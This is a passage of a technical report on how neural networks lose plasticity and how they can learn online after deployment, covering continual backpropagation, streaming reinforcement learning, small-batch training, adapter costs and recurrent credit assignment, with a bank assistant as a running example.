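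Weights also tend to grow, and a step of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less than a small one. The effect is stronger in networks that use normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard size. Doubling all the weights into a normalised layer leaves its output unchanged but halves their gradient, so a gradient step produces only a quarter of the proportional change in the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes this as a reduction in the network's effective step size.

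A third change is that the units in a layer become redundant. The effective rank measures how many independent directions the layer's activity really uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k × ln p_k)

Here p_k is direction k's singular value, computed from the layer's activity over many examples, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If four units use four directions equally, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the four units provide little more than one distinct feature. The network then has few features to build on when it starts the next task.

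Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that these changes are aspects of a single problem, which concerns the curvature of the loss. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move in some direction. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, contains this information, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. In a simplified network, the error on a new task splits into components, each with its own curvature λ, and the fraction of a component that remains after K gradient steps is

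(1 − η × λ)^K

With a step size η of 0.1, the error along a direction with curvature 0.1 almost disappears after 1,000 steps. If the curvature is 0.0001, 99% of the error remains. A network therefore can't learn a task in the available time if most of the error lies in nearly flat directions.

Prakash and colleagues measured the curvature of full networks at the start of each new task. In ordinary networks, the curvature vanished in most directions before learning failed. Dead units and redundant activity would both contribute to this, because each leaves fewer directions in which changing the weights has any effect. Remedies aimed at seemingly different causes also preserved the curvature. Experiments support the claim that the collapse causes the failure, but it has not been proved, and Prakash and colleagues have no results for language models.

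None of the simpler measures is a reliable warning sign. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made loss of plasticity worse without making any of the first three measures clearly worse. In one of Hernandez-Garcia's language models, the average weight shrank for twelve rounds after the decline began. In another, the proportion of nearly inactive units stopped rising after the fifth round, but the model kept getting worse at learning.

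### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to keep supplying the network with fresh random units. Continual backpropagation makes an ordinary gradient step and then does the following in each hidden layer:

1. It adds one to every unit's age and updates the unit's usefulness score u:

   u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its weights to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small.

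2. It excludes units below a minimum age, such as 1,000 updates.

3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate, such as 0.00001, and adds the result to a running total. With 512 units, the total reaches one after about 200 updates.

4. When that happens, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights, score and age are all zero. The algorithm then subtracts one from the running total.

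The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not change the network's answers at first. But the zero weights also give it the lowest possible score, so without the minimum age the algorithm would soon replace it.

With continual backpropagation, the network kept its ability to learn over 5,000 pairs of ImageNet classes, and the loss of accuracy in the 100-class experiment disappeared. Combined with slight weight decay, it also kept the ant walking. Resetting the whole network before each task would also preserve plasticity, but would discard everything useful the network had learned. On the 5,000th pair, the network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the images, while a fully reset network took about 125.

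### Weight decay, normalisation and noise

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step. This stops the weights from growing, but in the scrambled-digit experiment units kept dying. The ant needed such strong weight decay to avoid collapse that it got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. A method called Shrink and Perturb combines weight decay with a little random noise added to every weight, which can bring dead units back. It almost eliminated the loss of learning ability on scrambled digits, but only when the amount of noise was right.

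Normalisation does not solve the problem by itself. Dohare and colleagues tested a version that works on one example at a time, and it improved early results but led to a sharper decline later. Liu and Mou's network used layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each example, and still ended up at chance accuracy. Hernandez-Garcia's language models declined despite both layer normalisation and weight decay.

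Prakash and colleagues compared several remedies on four benchmarks, three of them from the Nature paper. The table shows on which benchmarks each remedy preserved the ability to learn. Spectral regularisation limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input. L2-ER, their own method, combines weight decay with a reward for high effective rank.

| Method | Scrambled digits | ImageNet pairs | 100 classes, five at a time | Ant, changing friction |
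|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | No | No | No | No |
| Weight decay | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalisation and weight decay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continual backpropagation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spectral regularisation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L2-ER | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of these results contradict the Nature paper, in which weight decay worked on the ImageNet pairs and continual backpropagation worked on the 100 classes. Each group's own method did best in its own tests. Differences in settings may explain the conflict, since several of these methods are sensitive to them. This sensitivity would be a serious problem for a deployed system. For the ImageNet pairs, Dohare and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, but an assistant that learns from its users can't repeat its future interactions with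 different settings to find the best ones.

Restoring plasticity also helps only where its loss is the main problem. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on simulated robots in continually changing environments, and the method generally did no better than the algorithm it was added to. The paper suggests that the bottleneck was stability instead.

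### Do abrupt changes cause the problem?

Most of these experiments switch suddenly from one task to an unrelated one. Liu and Mou object that the real world rarely changes like this. For example, "sick" has come to mean "cool", but people still use the old meaning.

A second version of the random-label experiment used gradual transitions to test whether abruptness matters. It blended each old label into an even split between all the possible labels, and then into the new label. With 50 small steps per transition, the network kept near-perfect accuracy throughout, whereas with abrupt changes its accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 sets. Gradually replacing old examples with new ones also worked well on text tasks.

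In their explanation, the weights sit at the bottom of a bowl in the loss. If the bowl moves only slightly, the weights are still inside it, and gradient descent can move them to the new lowest point. They prove this for cases where each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the previous one and training settles before the next change. Under these assumptions, every good solution to the old task has a good solution to the new one nearby. The proof shows how gradual change could preserve plasticity, but it doesn't establish that real changes have this form.

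Networks can lose the ability to learn even without abrupt changes, though abrupt changes make the loss worse. Dohare and colleagues also tested very small networks on a problem in which one input at a time flipped between 0 and 1. The error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tried. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these also became worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million weights fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens. When the languages rotated, this happened after 320 billion tokens, about a third sooner.

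The bank's assistant would face both kinds of change. Customers' questions may shift gradually over a year, but the withdrawal limit rises from 500 euros to 800 overnight. Phasing in that change during training would teach the assistant the wrong limit for a while.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the Nature paper, now hopes to solve both problems. In July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had left John Carmack's company, Keen, to build AI that learns in real time. His new company, Oak Lab, hopes to create an agent that runs on just 20 watts, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026).

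In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The proposed cure would give each weight its own step size, which the network would learn along with the weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights substantially. The network would also keep producing new random units and use training to identify the useful ones, as in continual backpropagation.

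The experiments in the Nature paper test only the second part, and only as a remedy for loss of plasticity. The ImageNet experiment does not measure whether the network can still distinguish earlier pairs, and the 100-class experiment keeps training on all the old classes. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, write that continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem".

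It could even make forgetting worse, because the usefulness score reflects only recent data. Suppose some units respond only to questions about mortgages, and the bank's assistant then gets 500 consecutive updates about lost cards. The mortgage units' scores would fall to less than 1% of their earlier values, making those units candidates for replacement. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score as a possible solution.

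Separate step sizes address forgetting more directly, but they have a limitation similar to that of elastic weight consolidation. In the earlier two-weight model, learning to output 1 for (1, 0) while still outputting 0 for (1, 1) required the second weight to fall as the first rose. But the second weight's gradient on the new example is zero, so no step size will change it. A new unit that responds to (1, 0) but not to (1, 1) would solve the problem, so the two parts of Sutton's proposal might work better together than separately.

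Sutton says Oak Lab hopes to combine them in the next couple of years. Javed, the company's co-founder, says developers could not start updating an existing model this way and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else.

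## Why updating on one example at a time is unstable

Loss of plasticity usually takes thousands of tasks or millions of steps to appear. A network that updates on single examples can fail much sooner, because one update of the wrong size can ruin previously good answers. Ordinary training avoids this by using batches. In reinforcement learning, many algorithms also store up to a million recent steps of experience in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it.

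Learning often collapses without these supports. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a warning from the 2015 paper that introduced DQN, a well-known game-playing algorithm. According to that paper, if DQN learned from each step as it came, it "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically".

### What batches and replay buffers hide

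Averaging the gradient over 256 random examples reduces its typical error to a sixteenth of what it would be with one example. Taking small steps on single examples can average out the error in much the same way, since 256 steps of size η/256 move the weights about as far as one step of size η on the whole batch.

This works only if the errors cancel. A hundred errors of equal size typically add up to about ten times one of them if their directions are random, but to a hundred times if they all point the same way. When examples arrive in order, consecutive ones tend to be similar, so their gradients are too. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) found that when a network learned to predict future frames, consecutive gradients were strongly correlated on continuous video but not on shuffled data.

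Reinforcement learning adds a problem of its own. Nobody tells a game-playing program how good a position is, so it compares its estimate with the reward it gets next plus its estimate for the next position. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ × v(next) − v(current)

Here r is the reward, v is the network's estimate of all future rewards, and γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If v is 10 at one position, the program scores one point, and v is 12 at the next position, then δ is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, and the update raises the first estimate. But the same weights produce both estimates, so the update also changes the target.

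Suppose the estimate is v = w × x, with x = 1 in one position and x = 2 in the next, after which the game ends. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. If w starts at 1, then δ is 0.98, and a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.049. The error grows with w, so 100 updates on this move alone raise w to about 120. An update on the end of the game multiplies w by 0.8, so w shrinks towards zero if the program alternates between the two updates. A long run of one kind of experience can therefore cause divergence where a mixture would not.

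### The step-size problem

Even when the gradient points the right way, a fixed step size does not determine how far the output will move. In a one-weight model with output w × x, one step changes w by η × error × x, so the output changes by

η × error × x²

With a step size of 0.05, the update removes 5% of the error when x is 1. When x is 10, it changes the output by five times the error, so the model ends up four times as wrong in the other direction. In a batch of 100, that example's gradient would have only a hundredth of the weight. An online learner could use a step size of 0.0005, but then it would remove only 0.05% of the error whenever x is 1.

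Nagumo and Noda published a remedy for linear models in 1967, now called normalised least mean squares. It divides the step size by the squared size of the input:

η = f / x²

The output then moves by a fraction f of the error, whatever x is. With several inputs, the divisor is the sum of their squares.

The normalised rule has two side effects. It gives examples with small inputs more influence over the final weight. If the target is 1 when x is 1 and 20 when x is 10, no single weight fits both. Ordinary least mean squares settles near 1.99, which fits the larger example almost perfectly, while the normalised rule settles near 1.5. The normalised rule also makes large weight changes when inputs are small. If x is 0.1 and the error is 1, removing 5% of the error changes the weight by 0.5, which changes the output for x = 10 by 5.

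### The Stream-X recipe

Elsayed and colleagues first measured how well existing algorithms learn without stored experience. They cut the buffers of three standard algorithms, DQN, SAC and PPO, to a single step, and gave deep networks to two older algorithms designed to learn step by step. Most of these did little better than random, even with the best of 30 settings for each task. The older actor-critic algorithm, which trains one network to choose actions and another to judge them, diverged on 35 of 50 simulated control tasks. Small buffers didn't help the standard algorithms much. Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the stream barrier.

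Their recipe, Stream-X, starts from the temporal-difference error and combines it with an eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients:

z ← γ × λ × z + g

Here g is the gradient of the current estimate, and the proposed weight change is u = δ × z. With the paper's settings (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.8), a gradient fades to about a tenth of its strength after ten steps. A reward can therefore change the estimates for positions that came shortly before it, even though the agent hasn't stored them.

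Stream-X also normalises each input by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, and it scales rewards by a running measure of their spread. Together with layer normalisation, this makes sudden jumps, like the one from x = 1 to x = 10, less likely.

Sparse initialisation sets 95% of the weights to zero. Training can still change them, but at first each unit responds to few inputs, so an update disturbs the answers to dissimilar inputs less. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) took sparsity further with a memory in which each update changes only the few entries that the current input activates. In a single small run, this memory learned about as well from one example at a time as from batches of 16, while the ordinary network used for comparison needed larger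 batches.

Finally, Stream-X limits overshooting. The 2024 version reduced the step size for the whole network when the error or the trace was large, which could make updates too cautious in big networks. The 2026 revision limits each weight separately:

v ← max(β × v, |u|)

w ← w + η × u / v

Here v tracks the largest recent proposal for that weight and decays slowly, with β = 0.99995. Because v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than η in one update. RMSProp, a common update rule whose scaling Adam also uses, has a much looser limit. It divides by a running average that responds only gradually to a sudden large gradient, so after a long period of small gradients, a large one can move a weight by up to 32 times the step size.

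The table gives results for two of the four Stream-X algorithms. On each task, a score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means the best average result of any method in the comparison. Each figure is the median score over all tasks.

| Tasks | Method | Stored steps | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Atari games | DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.66 |
| 58 Atari games | DQN | 1 | under 0.001 |
| 58 Atari games | Q-learning | none | 0.15 |
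| 58 Atari games | Stream-SARSA | none | 0.98 |
| 50 control tasks | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1,000,000 or 2,048 | 1.00 |
| 50 control tasks | SAC | 1 | 0.04 |
| 50 control tasks | PPO | 1 | 0.07 |
| 50 control tasks | Actor-critic | none | 0.003 |
| 50 control tasks | Stream-RAC | none | 0.52 |

Stream-X used one setting per algorithm for all the tasks in a group, so these results do not depend on tuning for each task. On the control tasks, it scored about halfway between random behaviour and the best result. On Atari, it beat DQN, which used a full replay buffer. But DQN dates from 2015, so this does not show that streaming methods match the best batch methods.

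No single ingredient explains the success. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the ingredients one at a time, a simulated humanoid depended most on normalisation, while the ant-like robot depended on the limit on updates. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) points out that Stream-X was restricted to environments where the agent can observe everything relevant. That restriction matters for an assistant, which rarely knows a customer's whole situation. The paper adds a form of memory to extend streaming beyond such environments.

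### Choosing the change in output first

Stream-X limits how far the weights move, but the output is what matters. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea behind normalised least mean squares to deep networks. Their method first decides how much the output should change on the current example and then solves for the step size:

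η = intended change / (g · d)

Here g is the gradient of the output and d is the direction the weights move in. For value estimates, the intended change is a fraction f of the temporal-difference error δ, and in the simplest version d is δ × g. The step size is then f / (g · g), which is the 1967 rule if the model is linear. The full method adds eligibility traces and scales each weight's gradient by its recent size.

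In the control experiments, f was 0.5, so each update was sized to remove about half the error in the value estimate. For the network that chooses actions, a typical update changed the probability of the chosen action by about 5%.

The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the weights, which is only approximately true in a deep network. Sharifnassab and colleagues tested this assumption on three simulated robots, with eligibility traces switched off. In 98% of updates, the actual change in the value estimate was between 88% and 107% of the intended change.

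They also compared their method with the 2024 version of Stream-AC, the Stream-X actor-critic algorithm, and removed its stabilising ingredients one at a time. The table shows average total rewards for two of the robots.

| Ingredient removed | Ant, Intentional | Ant, Stream-AC | Humanoid, Intentional | Humanoid, Stream-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,513 | 4,898 | 6,227 | 4,920 |
| Reward scaling | 5,423 | 558 | 5,534 | 1,011 |
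| Sparse initialisation | 3,818 | 2,039 | 2,503 | 610 |
| Input normalisation | 4,509 | 3,604 | 718 | 382 |
| Layer normalisation | 2,323 | 2,541 | 2,776 | 651 |

Choosing how much the output should change before setting the step size made reward scaling almost unnecessary, which makes sense because the step size then adapts to the network's sensitivity. Normalisation was still needed, as the humanoid did far worse without it.

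The method also has the same side effects as the linear rule. The step size depends on which action the agent took, so in principle training can favour a worse action over a better one, though Sharifnassab and colleagues saw no harm from this in their tests. If the current output is insensitive to the weights, even a modest change in it requires a large weight change, which can disturb other outputs.

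The bank's assistant would also need many updates to make a large correction. Raising the probability of "800" from 1% to 99% increases its logarithm by about 4.6, which would take about 92 updates at 0.05 per update, the size Sharifnassab and colleagues used for actions.

### Robots that adapt to changes

Learning from each step should be most useful when stored experience is out of date. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with a version of the ant experiment from the Nature paper on plasticity, in which the ant walked on a surface that alternated between high and low friction. SAC learned to walk on the first surface, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and stayed low. Using a smaller replay buffer did not fix this. Stream-AC recovered after each switch and did better on its fifth visit to each surface than on its first. The experiment does not show whether Stream-AC remembered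 how to walk on each surface or relearned it quickly.

Stream-AC also ran on a physical four-legged robot in a laboratory where people moved about and daylight changed. The robot learned to turn towards a set direction. It still had a persistent error after six hours, but this had nearly disappeared after ten. A separate, frozen network processed the camera images, so only part of the system was learning.

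In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) started with trained robots instead of untrained ones, which is closer to the situation of a deployed model. They used ordinary batches to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then switched to step-by-step updates and disabled a leg, moved the goals or made the floor slippery. The table shows the highest success rate each method reached during the next 1.5 million steps, averaged over five runs. The two bounded methods use the 2024 limit on overshooting, and the second also scales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size.

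| Method | Broken leg | Moved goal | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Streaming with bounded updates | 94% | 81% | 42% |
| Streaming with scaled, bounded updates and layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |
| Batch PPO | 49% | 9% | 4% |

The update rule made a large difference. Streaming with Adam did worse than batch PPO on the broken leg, so learning from single steps was not an advantage in itself. Batch PPO also used Adam, so comparing it with bounded-update streaming can't separate the benefit of streaming from that of bounded updates.

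The peak scores also overstate performance, because each is the best of about 150 evaluations. The version with layer normalisation averaged only 54%, 44% and 28% over the whole period. The slippery-floor results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the floor a friction coefficient of −1.8, and real floors don't have negative coefficients.

Results were weaker for robots that handle objects. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a new place reached 78% success, but success then fell to around 20% with every method. At best, a humanoid with impaired joints improved from 8% to 25% success at moving a box. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test whether any of the robots could still do the original task, so even the successful ones may have forgotten it.

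### Language models with a batch size of one

These robot experiments combine small batches, ordered data and moving targets. Researchers can test small batches alone in ordinary language model training, because developers shuffle the text and the target is always the word that came next.

Developers widely believe that small batches make language model training unstable. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) traced much of the trouble to β₂, a setting in the Adam optimizer. Adam scales its updates using a running average of each weight's squared gradient. At each update, it multiplies the old average by β₂ and adds a small share of the new squared gradient. If β₂ is 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 14 updates. That is about 6,900 passages of text with a batch size of 512, but only about 14 with a batch size of one. With so few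 passages, the average becomes erratic, which makes the updates erratic too.

Their solution is to make the average cover the same amount of text at any batch size:

new β₂ = old β₂ ^ (new batch size / old batch size)

Reducing the batch size from 512 passages to one raises β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999. With this correction, training was stable at a batch size of one. In thousands of runs with a model of 30 million weights, small batches did at least as well as large ones and were less sensitive to the other settings. The best step size for a batch of one was only about three times smaller than for a batch of 1,024.

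The result held for larger models. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the plain gradient step from the start of this report, with a batch size of one, matched a standard version of Adam with batches of 512. Adam with a batch size of one did better than the standard version, but Marek and colleagues didn't have enough compute to tune the standard version at this size. In a model with 124 million weights, where they tuned the step size for every method, Adam did equally well at both batch sizes and the plain gradient step did slightly worse. They also fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics problems, one at a time.

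This training differs from the clerk's correction in three ways. First, a single "example" in the main training runs was a passage of 512 to 2,048 tokens, so each update still averaged over hundreds of predictions. Second, those runs reduced the step size to zero by the end, which suppresses the remaining noise. An online learner can't do this because its training has no planned end. Third, Marek and colleagues suspect that small batches work well because language models stop training long before they have learned all they can from the data. Near that point, the average gradient shrinks while the noise may not, so larger batches may help again. An assistant that already answers most questions well may be closer to that point.

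### Small batches or ordered data?

Large batches do not remove the effects of data order. *I Have a Stream* (2026) trained image models on continuous video, in order, with 512 examples per batch. The models generally did better on later image tests when the similarity between consecutive gradients was closer to its level in ordinary shuffled training. Shuffling the video beforehand brought it closest.

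*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) also identifies correlated gradients as the main obstacle. Three video-learning methods did worse on sequential data than on shuffled data, and training on only the part of each gradient at right angles to earlier ones recovered the lost performance. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) had reinforcement learning agents also predict their own future internal activity, so that they would learn more from each video-game frame. Correlated frames made this training unstable until the researchers adjusted the gradients in a similar way.

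Tuning can largely control the noise and badly scaled steps that come with small batches, at least when the data are shuffled and the targets are fixed. Instability caused by the order of the examples is harder to fix, and in reinforcement learning that order also interacts with moving targets. Limiting the size of each update reduces the damage from one strange example, but it does not stop 500 similar updates from moving the weights in the same direction.

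A smaller step size does not solve this either. Suppose a model with one weight and an input of 1 learns with a step size of 0.01. If the data are shuffled, its estimate is a good average over a few hundred varied examples. If 500 questions about lost cards arrive in a row, everything the model learned earlier makes up only 0.7% of its estimate afterward. Keeping that share at 90% would require a step size of about 0.0002, and a clerk's correction would then remove only 0.02% of the error.

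## What each weight update costs

Small updates have to be repeated many times, so it matters how much memory and computation each one needs. For a large language model, memory is usually the bigger obstacle. The figures below are for a model with 70 billion weights that uses all of them for every token (a dense model).

### Two operations to answer, six to learn

To process a token, a model with 70 billion weights multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a sum. That takes 2 operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. Training adds a backward pass, which takes another 4 operations per weight, 2 for the gradient at the previous layer's output and 2 for the gradient of the weight itself. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per weight, or 420 billion per token.

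A gradient step on a 100-token correction takes as much computation as generating 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. That is little computation if one step is enough. But at the update size that Sharifnassab and colleagues used, the bank's assistant would need about 92 steps to replace 500 with 800, as much computation as generating about 27,600 tokens.

The same computation could instead be used for a longer context window, the amount of earlier text a model can use. In 2024, Rannen-Triki and colleagues compared the two options on a model with a billion weights. When the model had not been fine-tuned on old books, online updates with a window of 512 tokens gave better predictions for the computation used than a window of 2,048. After it had trained on enough similar books, the longer window was better. Online updates always improved the predictions, but were most useful when the text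 was unfamiliar.

### Sixteen bytes per weight

Models usually store each weight in 2 bytes, so 70 billion weights fill 140 GB. A common way of training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 for the weight used in the calculation
- 2 for its gradient
- 4 for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 for Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square

The total is 1.12 TB. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that fine-tuning a whole model usually requires about ten times as many processors as running it.

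The precise copy is especially important for an online learner that takes small steps. In bfloat16, the usual 2-byte format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even after a thousand such updates. In the 4-byte copy, these updates accumulate. Adam's averages are easier to give up, since Marek and colleagues found that, with a batch size of one, the plain gradient step did about as well as Adam. Without the averages, the model would still need 560 GB.

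The backward pass also needs the stored output of every layer. A model of this size might have 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers per token, which takes 1.3 MB per token at 2 bytes per number. A 100-token correction needs only 0.13 GB, but a 100,000-token conversation needs 131 GB. Training normally stores several such sets of numbers per layer unless it recomputes them.

### Why private weights cost more

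To generate a token, a server has to read all 140 GB of weights from memory. If it serves only one person, it performs about one operation per byte, though a current AI chip could perform roughly 300 in the time it takes to read that byte. Servers therefore generate tokens for many people at once, using each weight for everyone in the batch before reading the next. Up to a few hundred people can share each read.

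If each user has different weights, users can't share an update. A thousand full private copies would also take up 140 TB, and the operator would have to store, load and track them all. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on learning after deployment, predicts that such learning will first be used where many people can share an update, or where a company pays for weights trained on its own documents.

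Every clerk needs the same answer about the withdrawal limit, so one updated copy would be enough for the whole bank. The bank would need private weights for things that differ between clerks, such as how much detail each one wants in an answer.

### What adapters save

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A), and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

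The adapter in the table has about 273 million weights, assuming the same proportion applies throughout the 70-billion-weight model. The memory figures exclude stored activity.

| | Answering only | Training all weights | Training a rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 420 billion | about 280 billion |
| Memory | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | about 144 GB |
| Storage for 1,000 private versions | none | 140 TB | about 0.55 TB, plus the shared model |

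Adapters reduce memory much more than computation. The backward pass must still go through all the frozen weights to reach the adapters in earlier layers, and it skips only the frozen weights' own gradients. That leaves about 4 operations per weight instead of 6. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, also puts the computation at about 67% of full fine-tuning.

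Thinking Machines Lab points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them in the same batch. The server applies the shared weights to everyone's tokens together, then adds each person's correction. This takes only about 0.4% more operations, but the server has to read each adapter separately. For 256 people with different rank-16 adapters, it reads as many adapter weights as shared weights, which doubles the total it reads. With 256 full private copies, it would read 256 times as much as with one shared copy.

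### What adapters give up

An adapter can store less new information than the full model. Thinking Machines Lab compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, choosing the best step size for each. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters of sufficient rank learned as well as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. Low-rank adapters eventually began to learn more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Adapters also did worse when added only to the attention layers, which was once common practice. With large batches, they did worse than full fine-tuning, but this matters little for online learning, and both methods did best with small batches.

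Baseten (2025), a model-hosting company, found a similar limit in a test on writing clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while those of rank 8 and above did not. That total of about 30 million tokens is equivalent to 300,000 corrections of 100 tokens each, although corrections about unrelated facts might use up the adapters' capacity faster than similar medical notes.

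Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. Even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems, as Thinking Machines Lab had expected. If each attempt provides about one bit of information, whether the answer was right, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model with 8 billion weights had 3 million weights in which to store them.

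These results support using adapters for a limited amount of new material. They are weaker evidence about online learning, because the training data were fixed in advance. An adapter that learns from every conversation will eventually run out of capacity. The operator can then increase its rank, which takes more memory and compute, or merge it into the main weights and start a new one. Merging works well for an adapter that the whole bank shares, but merging a personal adapter creates a full private copy of the weights, which the adapter was meant to avoid.

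### Learning from delayed results

The resources an update needs also depend on how long ago the system gave the answer it is learning from. Suppose the assistant tells a customer on Monday that a transfer will arrive by Thursday, and the customer complains on Friday. To learn from the complaint, the system has to work out how its weights contributed to Monday's answer. This problem is called credit assignment over time.

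It is easiest to see in a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. A network with a single unit might compute

h_t = w × h_{t−1} + x_t

where h is the state, x is the input and w is a weight. The weight affects the current state directly and also through every earlier state. Backpropagation through time handles this by storing all the states and working backwards from the error. Its memory use grows with the length of the history. Developers often cut the calculation off after a fixed number of steps, so it misses the effects of anything earlier.

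Real-time recurrent learning, which Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1989, needs no stored history. Alongside the state, it keeps a sensitivity s, which measures how fast the current state would change if the weight changed:

s_t = h_{t−1} + w × s_{t−1}

If w is 0.5, the state and sensitivity start at zero, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, then the states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and the sensitivities are 0, 1 and 1. If the third state should have been 1, the gradient of half the squared error is (0.25 − 1) × 1 = −0.75, so the weight should rise. The network can compute this gradient from the latest state and sensitivity, no matter how many steps came before.

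The method scales badly. A layer of n fully connected units has n² recurrent weights, and the method needs a sensitivity for every combination of unit and weight, or n³ in total. Updating each sensitivity requires a sum over n units, so a single step takes on the order of n⁴ operations. With 1,024 units, that means about 1.1 billion sensitivities and 1.1 trillion multiplications per step, a million times as many multiplications as it takes to run the layer.

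Extra layers make this worse, because the state of an upper layer also depends on the weights below it. According to *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026), a straightforward version with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 sets of sensitivities, or 3,240 for 80 layers. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that the method is also exact only while the weights stay fixed. An online learner keeps changing its weights, so its sensitivities are partly based on weights it no longer has.

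### Cheaper approximations

One solution is to simplify the network. If each unit feeds back only into itself, each recurrent weight affects only one unit in its layer, and most of the sensitivities disappear. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* explains that this reduction holds for a single layer but not for an exact calculation across several. In practice, researchers apply the method to each layer separately and ignore how the weights of lower layers affect that layer's input, so the gradient is no longer exact. *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) extends E-prop, another method that runs forwards in time, to assign credit across layers as well. *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) can replace the exact calculation with RFLO, an approximation that needs less computation, in a system that learns to drive.

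Another approach skips most of the calculation without changing the network. Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning*, trained a network of 64 units to predict a wave whose frequency suddenly changed. Each unit normally passes on sensitivities from all 64 units, but in this experiment each passed on sensitivities from only 4. The table shows the average squared error after the change.

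| Method | Error after the change |
|---|---|
| No sensitivities passed on | 0.23 |
| From 4 of 64 units | 0.0015 |
| From all 64 units | 0.0006 |
| Backpropagation through one step only | 0.0015 |

Four connections recovered 84% of the full method's benefit, measured on a logarithmic scale. With 256 units, the same number of connections recovered 78%, using a sixty-fourth of the full method's computation. The approximation was also more stable than the exact method on chaotic data. However, all versions did worse on tasks where the network received an error signal only occasionally, as in the Friday complaint example.

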